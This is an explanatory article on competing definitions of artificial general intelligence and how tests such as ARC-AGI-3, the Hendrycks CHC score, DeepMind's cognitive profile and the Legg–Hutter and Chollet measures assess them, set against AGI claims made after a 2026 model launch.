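# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and what their tests measure

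## What the term means and what a definition must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's, unlike one that only plays chess or filters spam. Beyond that, researchers and companies disagree about how well the machine must perform, on which tasks, compared with which people, and what evidence would show that it exists. The same system can therefore qualify as AGI under one definition and fail under another.

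The disagreement intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there". He had been vaguer just before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. There he said that the point at which a model crosses "most people's AGI threshold" lay somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one, and admitted that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

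Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, stopped hedging and wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." The post also mentioned the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained the model, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang didn't define AGI in the post. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, found no mention of that definition in the September post.

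ARC Prize, the foundation that ran the most-cited test, was more careful. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which Astra had just set a record. The foundation called the result a major milestone in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and the foundation does not think they represent the open-endedness of the real world.

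A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has its own journal and conference on the subject, reviewed the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. There are many such tests, and they vary widely. They include the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from its design, Nils Nilsson's employment test, which is about doing human jobs, and tests with Atari games, robots and cars. More recently, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong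 evidence of generality.

Astra had scores in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The society found no direct evaluation of Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it found evidence only from earlier GPT models. The claims therefore went beyond what had been tested, though the missing evaluations are not evidence against Astra. The society concluded that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

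### Where the term came from

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and meant it to cover all of human intelligence. By about 2000, people were applying the term to chess programs, spam filters and shop guides that could talk. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a group of researchers who wanted to return to the original ambition. They were planning a book and could not agree on a title; neither "real AI" nor "synthetic intelligence" appealed to them. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested adding "general", and the group settled on the name in 2002.

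TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* credits Ben Goertzel with helping to popularise the term. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" for talking about real thinking machines. Around 2005 the physicist Mark Gubrud, a stranger to the community, joined one of its online discussions and correctly said that the phrase was his. He had used it in 1997, in a little-noticed article on military automation and technological risk.

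The group wanted to get away from narrow AI, such as a program that plays superb chess but cannot read a menu. This contrast between one task and many leaves open how many tasks a general system must do, how well, and compared with whom. Later definitions have answered these questions in different ways.

### The choices inside a definition

As Musser points out, level of ability and breadth of ability are separate dimensions, and a definition of AGI needs a threshold on each. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than anyone alive but does nothing else, whereas the first chatbots built on large language models were barely articulate but would attempt a poem, a translation or a sum. If breadth alone is enough, AGI has existed for several years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it has, and argued in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig that the language models of the day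 qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He also complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, a level well above the human one. Goertzel calls the human level itself "an arbitrary point".

A definition must also specify whether it measures what a system can do now or how readily it learns something new. ARC Prize takes the second approach and defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A machine that had memorised the answer to every exam ever set would do very well under a definition based on present skill but could still fail this one. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, similarly objects to systems that must first read the whole internet. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and learn much better.

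A definition that requires learning must specify what counts as learning. Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery suggested that AGI might require a model that goes on learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that as long as the system adapts to the person using it, it was a detail whether the memory is in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in a scratchpad where the model writes things down. The distinction matters because today's agents learn as they work if notes count as learning, but are mostly looking things up if only changes to the weights count.

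The human standard of comparison varies just as much. Writers on AGI have used the average person, the well-educated adult and the leading expert. Roytburg presents the Marcus–Brundage tasks as a way to make the well-educated-adult standard concrete, but very few well-educated adults could do one of them, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Many teenagers could do another, which is to master a new video game within hours. ARC Prize instead tested about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who finished that level. This excludes players who got stuck, so the standard is a little higher than "the typical person" suggests.

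The tasks an AGI is expected to perform have changed over the decades. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, when robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks a person can do at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones among these. Each change made AGI easier to test for and easier to achieve. People who disagree in 2026 about whether AGI is here or far off may simply be using definitions from different stages of this history.

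A definition also has to specify what the candidate is. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society treated this as relevant to what OpenAI can build but declined to credit Astra with the discovery, because abilities spread across several systems are not the abilities of any one of them. A definition could instead count a company's whole collection of models, tools and checking programs as the candidate. A claim to have built AGI would then apply to the whole collection, which customers who buy access to Astra alone would not be getting.

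Finally, definitions tend to leave out reliability and cost. Huxiu reports that the length of task GPT-6 can handle by itself drops from about 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. A claim that a model "can do a day's work" is therefore true or false depending on the required success rate, which the speaker usually omits. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, moved his old playlists from one music service to another, but needed three hours of supervision. As for cost, François Chollet, who created the ARC test, estimated in Science News that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle on an earlier version of the test in its efficient mode and up to $3,000 in another. Prices have changed a great deal since 2025, but a definition still needs to specify one.

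### Concepts for reading the tests

An *operational definition* states which observations would show that a system qualifies. In the classic example, Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think and substituted a conversation in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person. "Generally smarter than humans" is not an operational definition because it doesn't specify any tests.

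Adding a test raises the problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Passing a bar exam is decent evidence that a human candidate can practise law, because people who can answer the questions usually have many other abilities that the exam doesn't test. A language model may answer the questions without having those other abilities. Models that did well on professional exams in 2025 still invented material when they wrote legal briefs. David Rein of the evaluation group METR told Science News that the benchmarks companies report were reasonable for comparing models with one another but "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world". The way developers report results makes the problem worse. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, complained in the same article that many developers give one accuracy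 figure per test, without showing which kinds of question the model got wrong.

The *training distribution* is the range of material and tasks from which a system's training examples came. Suppose a model has seen millions of programs in Python and a few hundred in an obscure language. A request to sort a list in Python is well inside the distribution. The same request in the obscure language is *out of distribution* with respect to the language, but the problem and the method of solving it are still familiar. The term "out of distribution" therefore means little unless one specifies in what respect it applies.

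*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suspected contamination can undermine trust in a score even without proof. When o3 answered more than a quarter of the questions in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, Science News pointed out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the problems during development. This access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it left outsiders unable to tell how much of the score reflected mathematical ability.

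A model on its own takes in text and returns text. Its *harness* is the software around it that provides tools, memory and repeated turns. A reported score is incomplete without the harness used, because the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. ARC Prize measured Astra at 62.7% in its standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

Finally, a *jagged profile* is a mix of abilities far above the human level in some tasks and far below it in others. A common example from 2025 was a model that answered doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Jagged profiles are a problem for any definition that relies on an average, because a very high score on one task can hide a failure on another. Astra's reported results are also uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld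 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, although the two percentages are not directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty. The mathematics score is also close to *saturation*, the point at which scores are too high for a test to distinguish between systems.

### Definitions in public disputes

Researchers can use different definitions of AGI as long as each researcher states which one they are using. Contracts and regulations leave less room for multiple definitions, because they require some action when a system meets the condition. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once included a provision that depended on reaching AGI. According to Huxiu, the companies have since replaced it with a fixed term.

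Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI for such cases. A public body would grade a candidate definition on five criteria of fitness for settling disputes, then audit the authority behind it by asking who wrote it, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise it. All definitions go through the same steps, which are meant to reveal the assumptions in each. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side gets.

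Aguilera Briones tested this procedure on a claim similar to those of September, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, a profile of mental-test scores or efficiency of learning. Aguilera Briones could not judge the claim under definitions based on economic substitution without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Astra's results might change some of these judgements. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did the grading alone, and accepts that other people would have to apply the procedure independently before it could be considered validated.

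The paper's broader claim is that better evidence about AI systems will not end the argument, because the definitions measure different things and reflect different judgments about what is worth measuring. Huxiu's commentator argues nearly the opposite, that the dispute would have died down if a system had really reached AGI, so its persistence is a sign that AGI has not arrived. This is partly right, since a machine that passed every proposed test would leave little to argue about in practice. But a system can meet the easiest definition years before it meets the hardest, and in those years people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to call the system AGI.

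This is where the audit is useful. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and Huang had many more chips to sell. Both facts are reasons not to let him set the standard, though neither makes him wrong. ARC Prize has no comparable sales that depend on the answer, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not be proof of AGI. But the foundation writes its own definition, builds the test, certifies the scores and decides what the next test will be, and a regulator would want someone else to do some of those jobs.

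## AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities

The most familiar definition of AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised this definition, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position* that it does not specify which tasks or which people. Since 2023, researchers have made three serious attempts to specify both precisely enough to test.

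### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI", as the paper is known, was written by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and others, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. It sorts systems into a grid, with rows that rank performance against people and columns that separate narrow systems from general ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
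| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

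The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging in mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". The grid also lists such models as "Competent" narrow AI for their best tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports only this narrow rating and mistakenly gives them no level of AGI.

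The grid helps place other people's definitions of AGI. According to Morris and colleagues, anyone who thinks the language models of 2023 were already AGI is using Emerging as the threshold. Legg's definition is close to Competent. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional.

Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do. To count as AGI, it need not be conscious, work like a brain, control a robot or be on the market. But it must be able to learn new skills, because developers can't prepare it for every use, and it should detect when it needs human help and request it. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, since people may choose to give a very capable system little autonomy.

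*Levels of AGI* does not propose a test. It leaves open which tasks count, whether any are compulsory and what share a system must pass, though that share would be very high and probably below 100%. Testers would keep adding tasks and looking for things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Aguilera Briones adds that no procedure exists for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, so whoever does so will use their own discretion. The paper also has only two grades of breadth, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out several levels of generality.

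### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does supply tasks. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It bases its account of versatility on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests for people. Psychologists built the theory through a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across many people, presumably because those tests draw on a common ability.

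Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, made each worth 10% of the total score, and divided that 10% among narrower tasks. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
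| Mathematics | solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
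| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | say whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | react to a signal, copy text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four areas and GPT-5 in only one, long-term memory storage. GPT-5 also scored zero on parts of areas where its overall score looks respectable. These included avoiding invented facts, reasoning about images, holding sounds in working memory, adapting to a hidden sorting rule, and seven of the ten speed tasks.

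Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so there is no official score for Astra or any other recent model. In October 2025 they predicted that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. That year has passed, and there is no later score to check the prediction against. Anyone could score a newer model, since the definition consists of task descriptions that a person can grade by hand. This format makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but two careful graders may well arrive at different totals.

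Hendrycks and colleagues consider the lack of memory storage perhaps the most significant obstacle. Developers work around it by feeding long histories back into the context window, the text a model can take in at once, and they work around invented facts by attaching a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. A customer may not care that an agent relies on notes to remember things, but will notice if the notes stop being enough.

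### DeepMind's framework of 2026

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticized earlier tests for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Legg and Morris co-wrote the paper, so it is partly DeepMind's attempt to supply the measurements that its 2023 grid lacked.

The framework has eight basic faculties. Perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning have roughly their everyday meanings. Generation is the ability to produce outputs such as speech, text and movement. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning, resisting distraction and switching approach. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

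Testing would go in three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, in varied formats, and open to audit by a third party. Some should be easy for people and hard for machines.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, they work out what share of the sample the system beats, and show the ten results side by side as a profile.

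A system below the median in any of the ten faculties would probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the people sampled in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost all of them. Burnell and colleagues would want to scrutinize even that system further, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

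The choice of sample makes a large difference. Most adults who finished school have never written a program, so a model that writes a passable one would beat the median of this sample. It could still be far below the median programmer, the comparison used in the 2023 grid. Hendrycks and colleagues use a third standard, the well-educated adult, but their score of 100% represents mastery of every tested area, which few real graduates would reach.

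Tools cause another difficulty, because a memory test no longer measures memory if the system can search the web. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, including its harness, because people will use the whole system and developers often don't disclose its parts. They admit that this is a bit like deciding a person has become more intelligent after picking up a calculator.

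The framework has no results so far. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition on Kaggle, a data-science contest site, to build the missing tests.

### Adding up the abilities

Suppose two systems each score 80 out of 100 across ten areas. The first gets 8 out of 10 in every area, while the second gets 10 in eight areas and 0 in two. The arithmetic mean is 8 for both. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 8 for the first system and 0 for the second, because a single zero makes the product zero.

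The two rules differ in how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. With an arithmetic mean, a point gained in any area offsets a point lost in any other, so excellent mathematics can compensate for having no memory. With a geometric mean, proportional changes matter, so compensation gets harder as the weak area gets weaker. If the even system falls from 8 to 4 in one area, it can restore its mean by raising the other nine to about 8.6. If it falls to 1, the other nine would have to reach about 10.1, which is off the scale.

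DeepMind's condition requires a system to beat the median in all ten faculties, so a high score in one cannot make up for a low score in another. The 2023 grid might even rank the uneven system higher, because it is perfect in eight of ten areas and so does very well on "most" tasks, unless it scores zero on a compulsory skill such as learning.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies several such rules to the published scores. GPT-5 gets 58% by the arithmetic mean, a point above the official total, and close to zero by the geometric mean. The paper's preferred measure, which gives GPT-5 24%, averages the results of a family of rules ranging from the arithmetic mean through the geometric to the even stricter harmonic mean. In the example above, the even system would stay at 8 and the uneven one would get about 2.7. The paper argues that 24% is more believable because GPT-5 scored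 between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test, but percentages from unrelated scales can be close by accident.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If a slightly generous grader gave the uneven system 1 instead of 0 in its two weak areas, its total would rise only from 80 to 82, but its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 6.3. A profoundly deaf person who communicates by signing could also score 0 in auditory processing, and their geometric mean would then be 0, implying that they have no general intelligence. It seems reasonable not to let other abilities make up for poor memory, but absurd to treat hearing the same way, so a single rule for all ten areas is probably a mistake.

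Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, a comparison that doesn't fit well with adding up the scores. They also warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

### Whether current systems already qualify

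Some researchers think the human standard has already been met. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued this in 2023. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, made a similar case in *Nature* in February 2026. Put together, their argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence means competence across many kinds of task, and does not require perfection, a body or a human way of thinking.
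2. The right comparison is with an individual person, who also has gaps and makes mistakes.
3. Current language models are competent across a wide enough range of tasks.
4. They can take on new tasks from a description or a few examples, and this counts as learning.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the 1945 computer ENIAC to argue that a general system need not be perfect. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run any kind of program. Morris and colleagues reply that generality is not enough without reliable performance, so a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet sufficiently capable. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the *Nature* article, objects that Chen and his co-authors switch from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". A machine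 could have general intelligence in the everyday sense without meeting any of the technical definitions of AGI.

Chen told Johnson, who wrote up the argument for the university, that no individual human knows everything or can solve every problem. He argues that if individual people still have general intelligence, so do current models. This is a fair objection to requiring expertise in every field. But people's gaps vary from person to person, whereas almost every healthy adult can remember next week what a colleague explained today. A model that can't do this lacks an ability people normally share. Chen's side could answer that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, much as they point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. That answer would support calling the machine intelligent, but it would not show that the machine can do what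 people typically can.

The premise about the range of tasks has the most evidence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five kinds of generality: models handle many topics, many tasks, several media such as text and images, dozens of languages, and instructions their designers never foresaw. The San Diego group sorts the evidence into tiers of difficulty. The lowest tier includes ordinary conversation, and judges in a 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier includes gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problems in several fields. Johnson reports that leading models meet both. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which the group considers unnecessary because few people make any.

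However, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limit their claim to information tasks that people can pose and answer in language and that have "quantifiable performance". This leaves out much of what people do with their minds, such as managing a feud between colleagues over several months. The olympiad and doctoral-level results also call for the same caution as a model's pass in a bar exam. The evidence for competence is strong where good tests exist, but the argument does not cover most of the faculties for which Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in testing.

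The disagreement about learning is harder to settle. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rely on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. They say this extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task someone can describe. After Astra's release, Agüera y Arcas went further and suggested to Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes everything else possible. But a model loses what it learned in context when the context ends, unless the harness saves it. Burnell and colleagues think a robust system should keep what it learns. The San Diego group complains that industry leaders demand "instant learning", which is more than we ask of people, but people ordinarily remember a correction for a week. Definitions that make efficient learning the whole test of AGI are stricter still.

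Goertzel raised a different objection, telling Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. But the definition he helped to popularise uses what a person can do as the standard, so his objection partly counts in Astra's favour.

The argument establishes that models have reached the Emerging level, because Morris and colleagues place the 2023 essay's standard there, but not that they match a well-educated adult. Marcus (2023) rejected the essay's claim within about a week, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. Two years later he co-signed the definition under which GPT-5 scored a little over halfway to AGI.

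### The relativity argument

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that both sides' claims lack a definite meaning. He says "this system is AGI" is undefined until the speaker specifies T, the set of possible tasks; μ, how often each task comes up; Π, the scoring method; and B, the budget of computation, memory, time, examples and tools. He writes the complete claim about a system A as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). One of his nine conditions for AGI is breadth, which requires the system to reach a set score with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random according to μ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. The others include adapting to a new task, transferring experience between tasks and accurately estimating its chance of success.

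The same published scores for GPT-5 give very different totals depending on μ. With equal weight on all ten areas, it gets 57%. It gets 97% (29 points out of 30) if only general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count, and 28% (11 out of 40) if only the three memory areas and speed count.

But Majumdar also claims to have proved much stronger results, and some of the proofs don't support them. To show that the verdict depends on μ, he compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly. Nobody would call either a test of generality. A system might pass under every mix of tasks that anyone seriously proposes, in which case the dependence on μ would make no practical difference.

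He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can overturn the verdict, but this is true only for a system that already fails as many tasks as the definition allows. If the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and the system fails on 2%, the verdict changes only when more than 8% of the weight moves from tasks it can do to tasks it can't. His own proof uses a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate. A later theorem, on robustness, has a similar flaw. Its last step is valid only if the definition tolerates no failures, so a single weakness doesn't disqualify a system under a definition that tolerates some.

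Majumdar's final argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behaviour. He concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI in general, including one that the AGI itself runs. A laboratory can still estimate one system's success rate from a sample of tasks. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, the laboratory could in principle run them all.

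The term AGI can have meaning without these details, just as "tall" does when no one states the comparison group. Specifying them is still useful, and the three frameworks do so to different degrees. Majumdar objects that "human-level" doesn't refer to an agreed human population, and Burnell and colleagues address this by naming one. Hendrycks and colleagues state their weights. None of the three frameworks limits the resources a system may use on a task.

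### Whether human abilities fit machines

The two later frameworks take their tasks from research on people, and the categories may not apply to machines. Factor analysis groups tests by how scores vary from one person to another, so the ten areas of Hendrycks and colleagues partly describe how people differ. Machines may differ from one another in other ways. Brain damage can take away a person's language and leave arithmetic and chess intact, but Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which models' scores on many abilities closely followed the amount of computation used in training, so two abilities may rise together only because more computation improves both.

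Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10% of the total score, as much as reasoning. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties and would measure it separately, because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. Removing speed from the Hendrycks definition would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%.

The two papers also differ on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues separate working memory, storage and retrieval, as psychologists do. Burnell and colleagues regard short-term and long-term memory as mechanisms of the human brain, and prefer to measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. An agent that keeps good notes in a file could do well by that measure. Burnell and colleagues also add an ability with no direct human equivalent, the perception of text, because language models take in text directly without seeing or hearing it.

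Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for machines, and that researchers should check this before using them. For the 2026 framework, that would mean testing whether a system's profile predicts its performance at real work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings between people, but they say researchers still need to test these links.

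## AGI as efficient learning of skills outside the training data

Some researchers define AGI by how readily a system learns. The best-known definition of this kind is François Chollet's: "A system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data" (quoted in Toner, 2026). Chollet developed the idea in 2019, partly in opposition to an earlier mathematical definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter based only on performance.

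### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reduced dozens of informal definitions of intelligence to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they imagined an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Chess fits this pattern, and so does guessing how two tossed coins will land. The agent's universal intelligence is

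Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
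- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They gave simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation fitting the facts is the best. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average.

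The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. But an environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its description, so an environment with a description 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much, and one with a description 100 bits longer counts for practically nothing. Any particular office job would need a very long description, so doing it well would barely change an agent's score. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a person would do, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. A machine could therefore have high universal intelligence without being able to do what people do.

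Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) means ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell which of those will run for ever. Legg and Hutter reply that they are defining a concept, not proposing a test. Mathematicians likewise define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. A tester could estimate Υ by trying an agent in a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that accounts for running time. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warned that building a practical test was "not straightforward". The choice of reference computer can also change which of two agents ranks higher.

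The formula doesn't account for how the agent acquired its abilities. A huge table with a good response stored for every situation would score as highly as a brilliant learner, and Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" which one it is. They point out that fast learning raises the score, because an agent that takes a long time to understand an environment misses rewards while it learns. But this applies only to learning during the test, and the formula has no penalty for what the developer built into the agent beforehand.

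### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to measuring skill alone. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things too. A chess program's skill doesn't show that it can learn other things, because its engineers may have worked out how to play and built that into the program.

Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill at a task either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying unlimited data. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and in a new situation copies the action from the most similar one. With enough data it will play superbly, but it will be no better at learning anything else. Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at Dota 2 after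 training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet grades systems by how far they generalise, meaning how well they handle situations unlike those they have met before:

- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game never meets anything uncertain.
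- **Local.** An image classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs can sort new photographs of cats and dogs.
- **Broad.** A household robot that passes the coffee test can cope with kitchens its makers did not foresee.
- **Extreme.** A person can take on an entirely new task that has only abstract features in common with earlier ones.

In 2019 he thought that deep-learning systems were still at the local grade. He also distinguished tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are also new to its developer. If an engineer works out how to solve a type of IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program can solve puzzles of that type that it has never seen, but only because the engineer already worked out how. A test of general intelligence therefore needs tasks that are new to both the system and its developer.

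### Chollet's formula

Chollet separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces for a task. During training, the system receives situations and feedback and revises the skill program. During evaluation, the finished skill program handles new situations without the learning system.

Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required level of skill in evaluation. H(S) is its length in bits, and H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when x is already available. In other words, H(S | x) measures how much of the solution is missing from x. Chollet uses it to define three quantities:

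- **Priors**, P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
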